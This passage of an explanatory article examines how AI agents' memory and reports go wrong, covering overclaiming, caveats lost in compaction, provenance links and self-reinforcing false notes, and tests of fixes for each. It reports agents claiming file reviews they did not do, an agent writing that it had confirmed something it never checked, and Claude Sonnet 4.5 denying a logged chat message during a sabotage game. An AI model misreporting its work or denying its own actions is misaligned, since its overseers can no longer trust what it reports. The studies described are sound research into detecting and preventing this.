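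OverclaimBench is evidence against confusion, because the files fitted in the context window and the agent's own record contradicted its claim, but it doesn't rule confusion out completely. The record doesn't list unopened files, so the agent has to compare the list of files with its past calls and notice what is missing, which is a kind of output monitoring. In Ranjan and colleagues' experiment, most models failed to use evidence that was still in the conversation, even though the task had no more than 20 word pairs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured a drift towards the plan in agents' reports, which is also compatible with either explanation.

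The two causes can also work together. If we apply the multinomial model to files, the guessing bias g is the agent's tendency to answer "I read it" when it has lost track of whether it did. Training that rewards successful-sounding reports could raise g without changing source discrimination, d. The agent would then have to guess because it had lost the evidence, and its training would make it more likely to guess that it had read the file.

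### Observations that would separate the two

A direct experiment would separately vary whether the agent sees its execution log when it writes its report and whether it is rewarded for reporting success.

| | A report of success is rewarded | Nothing depends on success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not see its log | Both explanations predict false claims | False claims point to confusion |
| Agent sees its log | False claims point to incentive | Neither simple explanation predicts many false claims |

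If false claims persisted in the last case, the agent might be unable to read the log properly, or it might have learned a habit that continues without any reward. Telling a model that nothing depends on its answer does not undo its training. Researchers could look for such a habit by giving the same tasks to versions of the model from before and after the suspected training stage.

An incident from the AI Village shows why both conditions matter. In a game where some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the public chat that it was one of them and then denied having said so. Kozobarich reports that Sonnet kept denying the message after another agent produced the timestamped log. Saboteurs were supposed to avoid detection, so Sonnet had a reason to deny the message even if it knew it had sent it. The denials alone therefore don't show that it held a false belief.

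User corrections are ambiguous for a similar reason. Tang and colleagues found that in visibly resolved episodes, the agent usually corrected itself only after the developer objected. The objection may have supplied missing evidence, but it also made admitting the mistake the answer most likely to please the developer.

In another test, researchers could give the agent a list of all the files after a review and ask which ones it had opened. If it correctly marked the unopened files but had just reported a complete review, it could evidently have found out the truth, and confusion would be a poor explanation for the report. If it made the same errors on the list, the researchers could count the unopened files it marked as opened and the opened files it marked as unopened, then estimate d and g. OverclaimBench did not measure the second kind of error, because it automatically classed every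 run in which the agent opened all the files as complete, whatever the agent said about its coverage.

Researchers could also make the agent's outcome depend on whether its claim is true. In the shop, they might let the agent ship lamps to a waiting customer immediately, with a penalty if the stockroom turned out to be empty. An agent that had only exaggerated in its report would have a reason to check the stockroom first, while one that had mistaken its inference for a delivery would go ahead with the shipment, much as the Vending-Bench agents tried to stock the machine with goods that had not arrived.

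## Writing entries that stay marked as observed, inferred or planned

A careful entry can lose its caution when the notes are shortened. Suppose the shop's agent correctly notes on Thursday that "40 lamps should arrive today (supplier's date, not confirmed)". As the notes grow, a model shortens them and the entry becomes "40 lamps today", which a later session could easily read as a record that the lamps arrived. Telling the agent to be more careful would not help, because the original entry was accurate. The caution has to be written in a form that will remain after the notes are shortened.

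### Why shortening removes caveats

Developers judge memory systems by how little text they store, how fast they respond and how well they retrieve answers. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, points out that all of these measures reward dropping words the answer doesn't need, including most hedges, attributions and dates. "The Helsinki office owns the account" answers "Who owns the account?" equally well with or without "according to sales". Kwon hypothesized that a model keeps words that read as content and drops words that read as phrasing, such as "reportedly" and "(unconfirmed)".

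In earlier work, Kwon measured how often claims saved to memory lost the information about who made them and how sure that person was. This happened to 55% of memory entries drawn from conversational hearsay, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. Business email probably contains fewer hedges, so the gap does not show that models treat the same caveat differently in the two settings. The same kind of loss occurred in an unmodified copy of Mem0, a memory system for agents.

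In a small pilot, Kwon used an automatic check to find notes that had lost a caveat, and told the model to restore it. The model repaired eight of ten notes, using 23% more input text, but the final memories were no better. It had put the caveats back in brackets, and the next round of shortening removed them again.

A long-running agent may go through many such rounds. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured how many safety rules from 20 real agent configurations survived repeated compaction by Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the compaction prompt from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Although the prompt included an instruction to keep safety rules, only 53% survived one round and 10% survived five. Each round after the first kept, on average, about two thirds of the remaining rules. These were whole rules, which ought to be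 harder to overlook than a caveat inside a sentence.

### The same caveat in brackets and in labelled fields

Four notes in Kwon's pilot happened to have the restored caveat on its own labelled line, and three of those caveats survived. None of the four caveats in brackets did. Eight notes are far too few to prove anything, and they also differed in wording and length, so Kwon ran a controlled experiment.

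Kwon wrote 60 claims from seven areas, including office projects, medicine, news and scheduling. Each claim had two versions, which put the same caveat either in brackets after the claim or in fields labelled "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model received one version in a bundle of eight notes and had to shorten the bundle to at most 25 words or, in the tightest condition, 12. The other notes and their order were the same for both versions.

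A model given only the shortened text then checked whether the text presented the claim as established fact, with a qualification or not at all. It was not told which version the text came from. Three repeats at each word limit gave 360 matched pairs for each of two models.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat survived, in brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Caveat survived, in labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |
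| Claims on which labels did better | 37 | 30 |
| Claims on which brackets did better | 2 | 8 |
| Ties | 21 | 22 |

Kwon had written 50 of the 60 claims after seeing a disappointing result with the first ten, so the new claims may have favored the hypothesis. To test this, Kwon wrote another 60 and published a prediction before using them. On Haiku, labels again raised survival, from 13.1% to 28.6%. Survival was higher with labels for 38 claims and lower for one.

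A caveat can also disappear because the whole claim is dropped, which is usually less harmful. A reader may go back to the log if an entry is missing, but has no reason to check a claim stated as bare fact. With a 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28% of the bracketed claims into bare facts, compared with 11% of the labelled ones, and dropped 52% and 45% respectively. Most of the benefit of labelling at that limit therefore came from preventing false certainty. Across both limits, about half of Haiku's gain came from keeping claims that would otherwise have been dropped.

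Even with labels, Haiku lost the claim or its caveat about 70% of the time. Keeping an important entry out of the text that a model shortens is safer than relying on the entry's format.

### Which part of the format helps

The labelled version differs from the bracketed one in that it names its parts, puts them on separate lines and is slightly longer. Kwon therefore tried four more forms on the original 60 claims. The table applies all six forms to the lamps, with slashes for line breaks, and gives the survival rates that follow from Kwon's results.

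| Form | Example | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | The lamps arrive Thursday (per the supplier; unconfirmed). | 14% | 41% |
| Brackets and padding | The lamps arrive Thursday (per the supplier; unconfirmed). Filed with the rest. | 15% | 31% |
| No brackets | The lamps arrive Thursday. Per the supplier; unconfirmed. | 21% | 54% |
| Full sentences | The lamps arrive Thursday. This came from the supplier. It is unconfirmed. | 34% | 54% |
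| Separate lines | The lamps arrive Thursday / from the supplier / unconfirmed | 21% | 43% |
| Labelled fields | The lamps arrive Thursday / SOURCE: the supplier / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed | 30% | 56% |

Adding labels to the separate lines raised survival by about 10 points on Haiku and 13 on Sonnet. The padded form, the longest of the six, didn't help on either model. Padding appeared to hurt on Sonnet, but a scoring program that used no language model found the opposite, so Kwon claims only that padding doesn't help.

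The models differed in what else helped. Turning the clipped phrase into full sentences helped most on Haiku but made almost no difference on Sonnet, where removing the brackets helped instead. Kwon notes that testing either model alone would have supported a confident explanation that the other model's results contradict. The original hypothesis predicted the outcome correctly, but the reason for the outcome is still unclear. The practical advice is to state the caveat explicitly and to test the format on the model that will do the shortening.

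Full sentences did about as well as labels on both models, so a team that prefers readable notes could use them. The main remaining advantage of labels is that a simple program can check them. Kwon's program compares each entry with its source using three rules. If the source contains a hedge, the certainty field must not be "asserted". If the source names a speaker, the source field must not be empty, and if it gives a date, the date field must not be empty. Ordinary sentences are harder to check because people can express doubt in many ways. Kwon's earlier detector for lost hedges and attributions found only about half of them.

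Kwon compares the required fields to evidentiality, the grammatical marking of how a speaker knows something, which many languages require. In such a language, a shop employee who said that the lamps had arrived would have to indicate whether they saw this, inferred it or heard it from someone. English leaves this to optional words such as "apparently", whose absence is harder to notice than an empty source field. Software can also make the field compulsory by restricting the model's output to text that fits the form.

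### What labels cannot do

A form can require an agent to choose a label, as grammar can require a speaker to choose a marker, but neither ensures that the choice is correct. An agent can fill in every field and still write "CERTAINTY: asserted" next to a rumour, and Kwon's program will detect the error only if the source contains a hedge that it recognises. In another pilot, a model filled in all the fields for ten notes and marked eight of the sources as rumour or hedged. This is encouraging, but ten notes are too few to show how often a model picks the wrong label.

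Labels also did badly when sources disagreed. One of Kwon's claims was that the Helsinki office owned a customer relationship. Sales had said so, but the account plan listed Berlin. The form had only one source field, so both statements had to go into a single compressed clause, much like the brackets the form was meant to replace. On the seven claims of this kind, labels helped by about 12 points on Haiku and hardly at all on Sonnet. A second source field might fix this, but Kwon has not tested one. In the shop, if the carrier reports 40 lamps and the stockroom counts 38, the simplest solution is to write two entries.

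The experiment tested only two models, both from Anthropic and both since replaced by newer versions. The benefit appeared at very tight word limits and was small at looser ones. Kwon wrote the claims and filled in the fields correctly beforehand, whereas a real agent has to do this itself. The models under test also did most of the scoring. Kwon checked 50 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with 43, but a sample that small can't rule out a scoring error as large as the effect.

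### Telling the agent that its record contains earlier claims

Another approach is to tell the agent, once, how to treat everything that survives compaction. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, tested this on a real failure from a coding session. A simulated user had asked an agent, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, to fix the stray spaces and line breaks in text copied from a terminal program. The agent worked out how to intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so, but compaction happened before it had written the code. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copy function was inaccessible.

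Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing only how the history was shortened, and counted how often the agent carried out its original plan. Their method, TC, shortens the history with software instead of a model. It keeps all the agent's messages to the user word for word, along with a short line for each tool call, and drops tool results and private reasoning. It also adds guidance on what kinds of content are missing and how to look them up, and a note that statements from before compaction are earlier claims, not verified facts.

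| What replaced the history | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no compaction) | 15 of 15 |
| TC | 24 of 35 |
| TC without the guidance | 20 of 35 |
| TC without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| pi-vcc, a shorter digest made by software | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

Removing the guidance lowered the number of successful runs from 24 to 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected only a large effect, so the guidance may help moderately or not at all. The guidance did change what agents looked up. With and without it, agents made 37 queries to the stored history. Eight of the queries made with guidance were about the design or earlier decisions, while none of those made without it were. Six of the eight returned the original plan, and five of those six agents used it immediately and succeeded.

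TC's advantage probably comes mostly from keeping the agent's own words. pi-vcc doesn't use a model to write a summary either, but it keeps the agent's messages only for the most recent part of the history, and it did no better than the model-written summary. On a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, a version of TC without access to earlier reasoning kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs, while the model-written summary never did.

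The summaries also presented an open question as a finding. All 35 Qwen summaries contained some negative statement about reaching the copy function, and 26 said outright that reaching it was impossible, although the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated this as their own conclusion, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. This is a reality-monitoring failure, in which the agent remembers an inference made while writing the summary as a check it carried out. Most of these agents knew in general that they were working from a second-hand record, but they did not keep track of where each claim came from, which is a reason to mark individual entries as well as the record as a whole.

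Woolford and Suzuki studied only one decision in one session, and the best method was their own. The harm caused by the summaries is also uncertain, because the wording of the summaries did not clearly predict which agents lost the plan in the Qwen runs.

### Linking a claim to what supports it

An entry marked "observed" is only as reliable as whoever wrote it. For many observations, the surrounding software can write the entry instead of the model. When the supplier's system accepts the order, for example, the software can copy the order number, quantity and time from the tool result. It can also reject any entry that a model marks as observed without giving the identifier of a real result.

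An identifier proves only that the result exists. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues treat the link between a result and a claim as a candidate if the records show only that content from the result went into the claim. Someone still has to confirm that the result supports the claim.

Links are also useful after the entry is written, because a true entry can become false when something it depends on changes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, using agents that publish software. An agent might remember that a library passed verification and so skip a repeat check. The library passed because a component it uses had passed, and the component passed because its signing key was valid. If somebody later revokes the key, the announcement names only the key, so the entry about the library is still marked "passed" and an agent that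 retrieves it sees nothing wrong.

A version v passes only if its own conclusion stands and everything it rests on also passes:

pass(v) = own(v) and pass(u), for every version u that v directly rests on

Their system, Tether, stores those dependencies. It instructs the model that writes the memory to record a pass only if the verification tool returned one, never because the model reasoned that the object should pass. The model also lists the exact versions that the verdict depends on. Before an agent reads the memory, a program follows these dependencies through the entire store. If anything in the chain has failed or has a newer version, the program changes "passed" to "not established" rather than "failed", since the object may still be fine. The agent can then run a new check.

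Wang and colleagues tested Tether on 60 simulated histories with 720 requests to publish something.

| Memory | Published despite a failure further up the chain | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts without links | 62% | 1.08 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether was therefore almost as safe as checking everything, with 37% fewer verification calls. A cruder method, which withdrew every earlier verdict after any failure, was equally safe but needed 32% more calls than Tether. The links took up 11% of Tether's storage, and writing them increased the memory writer's token use by 21%. Following them took well under a millisecond. Tether also caused some unnecessary checks by withdrawing 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct. In each case, something in the chain had a newer version, but the old one was still fine.

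These results depend on the writer recording the links. In the main test, users described the dependencies in the same session in which the agent verified the objects. When the description came one verification session earlier, the writer captured 84% of the links, and agents published 9.4% of the objects with a failure further up the chain. When it came two sessions later, the writer captured 66% of the links, and agents published 22.1% of such objects. Agents published one of 370 such objects when the recorded chain was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed both links and announcements of failures, and agents using it published 30% of such objects even in the main test.

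A missing link is hard to notice because the entry looks the same as one that depends on nothing else. The best time to record a link is when the agent makes the claim, while the evidence is still in its context window. In the shop, the web stock figure should link to the stockroom count it came from. If an employee later corrects the count from 40 to 38, software can flag the web figure, even if the correction doesn't mention the web shop.

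### Separating what was seen, reported or out of date

An observation can also become unreliable without notice. In *WorldLines*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) built a memory called ObsMem for a simulated household robot. If the robot puts a laptop on the sofa, ObsMem stores the location as observed, but if a resident says the laptop is there, it stores this as a report. It keeps separate records of past events, the current and earlier states of objects, the reliability of each belief, and commitments such as promises and schedules. It never overwrites past events, and a promise to move the laptop does not change the laptop's recorded location.

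Fixed rules give each belief the first status that applies:

1. It is contradicted if any evidence conflicts with it.
2. It is uncertain if several later events, or fewer events involving several people, could have changed the fact.
3. It is stale if at least one later event could have changed the fact, or if the robot only heard about it.
4. Otherwise it is fresh.

"Stale" is an odd word for something Bob said a moment ago, and a shop would do better with a separate status for unconfirmed reports. The rules also allow for changes the robot does not see. If Bob enters the room outside the robot's view, the memory can mark the laptop's location as uncertain, even though nobody has said it moved.

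On 310 questions about events in the household, ObsMem scored 0.713 out of 1 for answer quality, and the best of four other memory systems scored 0.575. In a smaller test of 62 questions, removing the reliability records lowered ObsMem's score from 0.699 to 0.651. The score fell most on questions about things that had been hidden from the robot, from 0.278 to zero, but there were only six of these questions. Removing the step that selects which records to use lowered the overall score much further, to 0.435. The simulator also supplied information about who had seen each event, which a real robot or shop would have to work out.

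An agent may also have several explanations for what it saw. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an outside service that repeatedly fails to respond. An ordinary memory might record that the service has failed. The agent then avoids it and never finds out that the problem was temporary. Their system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations with a probability for each. When new evidence of strength Δ supports an explanation with probability p, the new probability is

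1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

Evidence with a strength of 0.3 would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.65. Evidence for a rival explanation cuts the probability to 0.25. BeliefMem had the best average results on two benchmarks, one on long conversations and one on simulated household tasks.

In the shop, the agent could keep both "the lamps are late" and "the lamps came but nobody logged them" as possibilities in this way until someone checks the stockroom. The formula treats every piece of evidence as new, so the agent should change the probability only in response to outside observations. If it reread its own note three times and counted each reading as evidence of strength 0.3, the probability would rise from 50% to 83% even though it had observed nothing new.

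Entry types can also determine what survives compaction. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose sorting each line of an agent's memory into one of five types and treating each type differently. Their method keeps safety rules word for word, and a program checks that none are missing. With this method, 96% of the rules survived five rounds of compaction. A rule that survives should also keep its caveats, because its wording doesn't change.

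But the same scheme allows past events and observations to be discarded. That may suit a coding agent that no longer needs to know what it edited yesterday. It would be a poor choice for the shop, where the stock figure depends on a past event, the arrival of the lamps. A better rule would keep any observation that a current entry or an unfinished plan links to.

### When execution provenance does not help

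Execution provenance, a detailed record of which tool call produced which result, makes some evidence easier to find. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, using 2,000 questions about the logs of 1,207 agent sessions. A search succeeded if it returned every passage that the question writers had marked as evidence, within a limit of 2,048 tokens.

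| What the search used | Found all the evidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed-length pieces of the whole log | 53.6% |
| Fixed-length pieces of tool inputs and results only | 58.8% |
| Each tool input or result as a separate unit | 72.8% |
| The same units with links between them | 78.4% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving out the other text and keeping tool inputs and results separate. Part of this improvement was built into the test, because the question writers took evidence only from tool inputs and results. The links added 5.6 points overall. They helped most with questions that needed several facts from different events (12.8 points) and made no detectable difference to questions that asked for one fact. With a limit of 256 tokens, the links slightly reduced the amount of evidence found.

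Finding more evidence did not reliably lead to better answers either. On 315 of the harder questions, a model answered 71.8% correctly using pieces of the whole log and 77.8% using linked units, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12 points. In the wider answer study, about half of the searches that missed some evidence still led to a correct answer.

To answer a simple question, such as whether the supplier accepted the order, the shop therefore needs only the order's tool result, stored where someone can find it. Links help more when an employee wants to know how a customer bought six lamps that were not in the stockroom, because the answer is spread over the tracking request, the notes and the stock update.

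### The lamp delivery as four entries

Suppose again that the agent asks the carrier about the lamps on Thursday morning and the request times out. The record could then contain these entries, and "40 units received" would not be among them.

| | Claim | Type | Source | Time | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier accepted an order for 40 lamps and gave Thursday as the delivery date | Observed | Supplier's ordering system | Monday 10:12 | Result of the order call | Confirmed |
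| 2 | 40 lamps will arrive on Thursday | Inferred | Agent | Monday 10:13 | Entry 1 | Unconfirmed |
| 3 | Add the lamps to the web shop's stock once someone has counted them | Planned | Agent | Monday 10:13 | None yet | Waiting for a stockroom count |
| 4 | The tracking request timed out | Observed | Tracking tool | Thursday 09:05 | Error from the tracking call | Arrival unknown |

The surrounding software writes entries 1 and 4 from the tool results, and the model writes entries 2 and 3. "Confirmed" in the first entry refers only to the supplier's reply. The wording of each claim also fits its type, so a reader who sees only "40 lamps will arrive on Thursday" would not think the lamps had already arrived.

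If a stockroom scan later counts 38 lamps, the software adds a fifth entry with that result. It changes the status of entry 2 to "contradicted" but leaves its text unchanged, so the record still shows what the agent expected. The agent can then carry out the plan using 38. Entry 3 becomes "done" when the web shop returns the new stock figure.

| Field | What it costs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
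| Type | One word, and splitting any sentence that mixes an observation with a conclusion | An inference or plan that reads like an event |
| Source | A few words, and a second entry when sources disagree | Confusing the agent's own conclusion, or the supplier's promise, with a count in the stockroom |
| Time | Almost nothing if software adds it | Treating an old observation as current, or relying on a check that came before the last change |
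| Evidence | The most of any field: storage, extra writing, and a log that someone has to keep | Claims with no outside result behind them, and old conclusions that outlast a correction |
| Status | Regular updates, and some checks that turn out to be unnecessary | Treating a plan as done, or acting on an expectation that has already proved wrong |

Four such entries are far longer than "40 units received", and an agent would waste a lot of effort recording every passing thought this way. The full form is worth using for claims that lead to an action, such as changing stock, paying a bill or telling a customer something. Software should store these entries outside the text that a model compacts, and the summary can refer to them by number. If the summary has room for only one line, "No confirmation as of Thursday 09:05 that the 40 lamps have arrived" makes the doubt the main point of the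 sentence, so a model cannot remove it as easily as a remark in brackets.

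## Checking a record before acting on it

Many records don't mark their entries as observed, inferred or planned, and even when they do, the marks can be wrong. Someone who opens the shop's notes on Thursday afternoon therefore has to decide which entries to trust before changing the stock. People face a similar decision about their own memories, and the question they ask themselves affects how often they judge correctly.

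### Asking where a memory came from

In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson published two experiments in which people looked at a picture and then read a text about it. Nuest describes the design in *And That's the Way It Was?* (1993). For some people, the text mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Some then took a yes-or-no test on whether each object had been in the picture, while others took a source test, which asked whether each object had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misleading text caused errors on the yes-or-no test but not on the source test.

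The wording of the first experiment allowed other explanations. People might have answered "yes" because they trusted the text, even though they knew they had not seen the object. The instructions for the source test might also have warned people that some objects appeared only in the text. In the second experiment, Lindsay and Johnson asked the yes-or-no group whether they remembered seeing each object, removed the possible warning from the source test, and got the same results.

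Neither experiment included a delay, so Nuest repeated the second one with a one-week interval. The source question still prevented the errors. People with strong mental imagery remembered the picture better than others did, but the text also misled them more easily.

A person can answer a yes-or-no question from a feeling of familiarity, but a question about the source makes them look for the origin of their belief. In the shop, it is therefore better to ask "What showed us that the lamps arrived?" than "Did the lamps arrive?"

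The source question works less well when the same detail came from several places. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* reports that an earlier memory test helped people tell sources apart when every item on the later test had only one source, but made confusions more common when some items had appeared in several. The number 40 is such a detail, since it appears in the order, the supplier's reply and the notes.

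Sanders, Cowell and colleagues (2022) note in *Boosting confidence without boosting performance* that people often express high confidence in a misremembered source. An earlier study found that this happens more often when people are very sure they remember the item itself.

### Missing details and missing log entries

People sometimes reject an event because they don't remember a detail they would expect to remember. Someone asked whether they had ever broken an arm might reason, "I'd remember that." Psychologists call this the distinctiveness heuristic. Daniel Schacter and colleagues studied it in the 1990s with lists of related words, which can lead people to falsely remember a related word that wasn't on the list, such as "music". People who had studied the words with pictures made fewer of these errors than people who had studied the words alone. They presumably expected to remember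 a picture, and when they didn't, took that as a sign that the word was new.

The heuristic fails if the event would have left no distinctive memory. For example, a person who can't recall locking the door this morning may well have locked it. The heuristic also leads people to reject real events whose details have faded and to accept false ones they have imagined in vivid detail.

Likewise, the value of a missing log entry as evidence depends on how complete the log is. Suppose 80 of every 100 deliveries arrive by Thursday afternoon and the log captures 95% of arrivals. Then 24 deliveries will have no entry, 20 that have not arrived and 4 that arrived but were not logged. If the lamps have no entry, the chance that they have arrived is 4 in 24, or 17%. If the log captures only half of arrivals, the chance is 40 in 60, or 67%.

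An employee can estimate how complete the log is by picking 20 past deliveries that certainly arrived and counting how many appear in it.

### A fact that has gone out of date

Agents often depend on memory software that rewrites conversations as short, separate facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how two such products, Mem0 and LangMem, handle a fact that stops being true. In Kwon's invented conversations, someone mentions early on that an employee, Alice, has become an administrator. Alice later loses her administrator rights. An agent then uses the stored memory to decide whether to grant, deny or escalate Alice's requests for access.

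When the same conversation included the correction, both Mem0 and LangMem updated the memory, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened in a session that neither product processed, both kept the promotion as a current fact in all four conversations. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's memory and 75% with LangMem's. Mem0's entry gave an approximate date for the promotion, but not when anyone had last confirmed it.

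In the shop, a correct count of 40 lamps can go out of date in the same way if an employee sells five over the counter and doesn't tell the agent.

Kwon argues that such products also turn hedged remarks into flat facts. Some remarks in the Mem0 and LangMem tests were casual but not really hedged, such as "Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday". A smaller test of a third product, Zep, gives clearer evidence. Zep stored 11 of 12 rumoured promotions as flat facts. It also dropped the source from all 12 claims that named one, but it never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact.

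In one test, telling the fact-extraction model to preserve hedges cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that had been made confidently from the start.

### Confident wording and stated sources

Kwon tested how agents respond to different wordings of the same false claim, that Alice is an administrator, by putting each wording directly into their instructions. The table shows how often each model granted Alice access she should not have had.

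| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Falsely attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
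| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests Kwon chose, so the contrast between rows matters more. Naming a user as the source made little difference except on Haiku, but a hedge made a large difference on every model.

Kwon also reversed the error, making Alice an administrator whose level the memory falsely gave as lower. When the memory gave that level without a hedge, all three models tested denied every legitimate request, so the agents were not simply inclined to grant requests. In a second task, where agents approved spending from a budget, the stated source again made no difference. Hedges worked less well there, and GPT-4o mini approved just as much when the budget was "probably" a certain amount as when the amount was given without a hedge.

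"Reportedly" was an especially weak hedge. Four of the five models granted as much access after it as after a flat statement, and Llama granted nearly as much. GPT-4o mini and Llama did not address the doubt in their written reasons for any of the 19 grants examined for each, while Sonnet addressed it in 18 of 19 and granted access anyway. An agent can therefore notice that a claim is unverified and still act on it.

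Apart from the two Claude models, these models were already old when Kwon tested them. A newer one, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests on average when the claim was hearsay. Newer models may therefore handle hedges better, but "the lamps may have arrived" is still better wording for a record than "the lamps have reportedly arrived".

### Tags, distrust and a second source

An operator might try tagging doubtful entries as "unverified". Kwon measured the effect of such a tag when the memory was false and, in a separate run, when it was correct.

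| Model | False memory, no tag: wrong grants | False memory, with tag: wrong grants | Correct memory, with tag: needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag made the Claude models much safer, but it also made them escalate many requests they could have decided correctly. It prevented no wrong grants on GPT-4o mini and still caused needless escalations, and it did not change Qwen's behavior.

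Kwon's explanation is that agents ignore a label next to a confident statement but respond when the statement itself is tentative. The budget task somewhat supports this. GPT-4o mini made no wrong approvals when the statement itself described the figure as recorded but never reconciled. When a similar remark followed the figure in brackets, the model made as many wrong approvals as it did with no remark. The two results came from different sets of requests, but they are a good reason to test the exact wording.

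Kwon also told agents that the memory was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. This stopped all the wrong grants, but the agents also escalated every request when the memory was correct, because they had no other information to use. A warning can help people more. In an experiment by Christiaansen and Ochalek, which Nuest describes, people saw slides of a shoplifting and read a misleading account. A warning 45 minutes later removed the effect of the account, because the participants still remembered the slides.

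An agent needs something similar to fall back on. When Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory with Alice's true access level, they made the right decision every time, with no wrong grants or escalations. They did so even without being told to distrust the memory.

The directory was always right, and the agents' instructions called it authoritative, so an agent that ignored the memory and read only the directory would have scored just as well. The experiment shows that access to a reliable source can fix errors that tags leave in place, but not that agents can weigh two doubtful sources against each other. The second source also has to be independent of the first. If the shop's dashboard copies its delivery status from the agent's notes, it will show "received" whenever the notes do, even if the lamps never came.

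### What happens when an agent rereads its own notes

A false note can also lead an agent to write more false notes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* using an invented fact, such as a company's value of 68.91 million. An agent's store began with ten records, some of which gave the value with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, asked the agent for the value and added the answer to the store, never removing any records.

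When nine of the ten starting records were false, most runs ended near one extreme or the other. Out of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with more than half of the records false, 39 with less than about a third false, and eight in between. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, seven of the agent's first eight records were false. In one run it answered correctly and the store ended 7% false, while in the other it copied the error and the store ended 99% false. Even when only one of the ten starting records was false, half of Gemma's 20 runs ended mostly false.

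The average effect of one new record is simple to calculate. If a store has n records, a share f of them are false, and the agent writes a false answer with probability γ, the expected change in f is

(γ − f) ÷ (n + 1)

With 10 records, half of them false, and a 70% chance of a false answer, the false share rises by 1.8 percentage points on average. With 100 records, it rises by 0.2 points. The formula doesn't predict how a particular run will end, because chance can push the store either way. In a first set of 15 runs, the direction after about two steps predicted the outcome in 12. Chen and colleagues could not explain why the outcome was settled so early.

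### Early checks and informative marks

Chen and colleagues then replaced some of the agent's answers with true records, as if someone had checked the fact at those steps. Each comparison kept the number of checks the same and varied only their timing. The table gives the share of runs that ended mostly false, based on 15 runs per figure.

| When the true records arrived | 15 checks in 150 steps | 45 checks in 150 steps |
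|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 20% | 7% |
| Spread evenly | 33% | 20% |
| All at the end | 40% | 47% |
| No checks | 47% | 47% |

Early on, adding 15 true records to a store where nine out of ten records are false lowers the false share from 90% to 36% (9 out of 25). Near the end, when the store might hold 145 records, 130 of them false, adding the same 15 would lower the false share only from 90% to 81%. Early checks also improve what the agent reads before it writes its later notes.

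The order of the schedules is more reliable than the percentages. In a larger experiment, with 220 runs for each schedule, early checks again worked best and late ones worst. But 79% of the runs without checks ended mostly false, compared with 47% in the table.

Marking where each record came from made some models copy false records less often and others more often. In Chen and colleagues' tests, all five models did better with random marks than with marks that pointed away from the truth, and better still with marks that pointed towards it. Partly informative marks did not fit this pattern, so the benefit doesn't grow smoothly with the marks' accuracy. Random marks gave results closer to those of misleading marks than to the midpoint between misleading and truthful ones.

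A label such as "written by the agent" would therefore help the shop little, since it applies to both true and false notes. A label such as "copied from a stockroom scan" is more useful, as long as software adds it only when there was a scan.

Agreement among an agent's records is no substitute for checking them. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that stored an answer only if it matched the majority of the records the agent had just read. The filter helped or did no harm when most of the stored records were true at the start. When most were false, it rejected the corrections, and all three models in a follow-up ended with records that were about 99% false.

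These results depend on the artificial setting. The agent answered the same question 150 times and could not look anything up. Its records were also chosen at random, while real systems usually retrieve the records most similar to the question. With retrieval by similarity, runs that began 10% false ended mostly false 3% of the time, compared with 53% under random choice. Runs that began 90% false ended mostly false every time, up from 93%. Only two models had enough data for this comparison.

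The invented facts also made copying more likely than familiar ones would. In a test with real capital cities, models copied a unanimous false answer 71% of the time for the cities they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. A model can't know from its training whether 40 lamps arrived in a particular shop, so the invented facts are probably closer to the shop's situation. But the shop can replace an old count with a new one, whereas the experiment never removed its false records.

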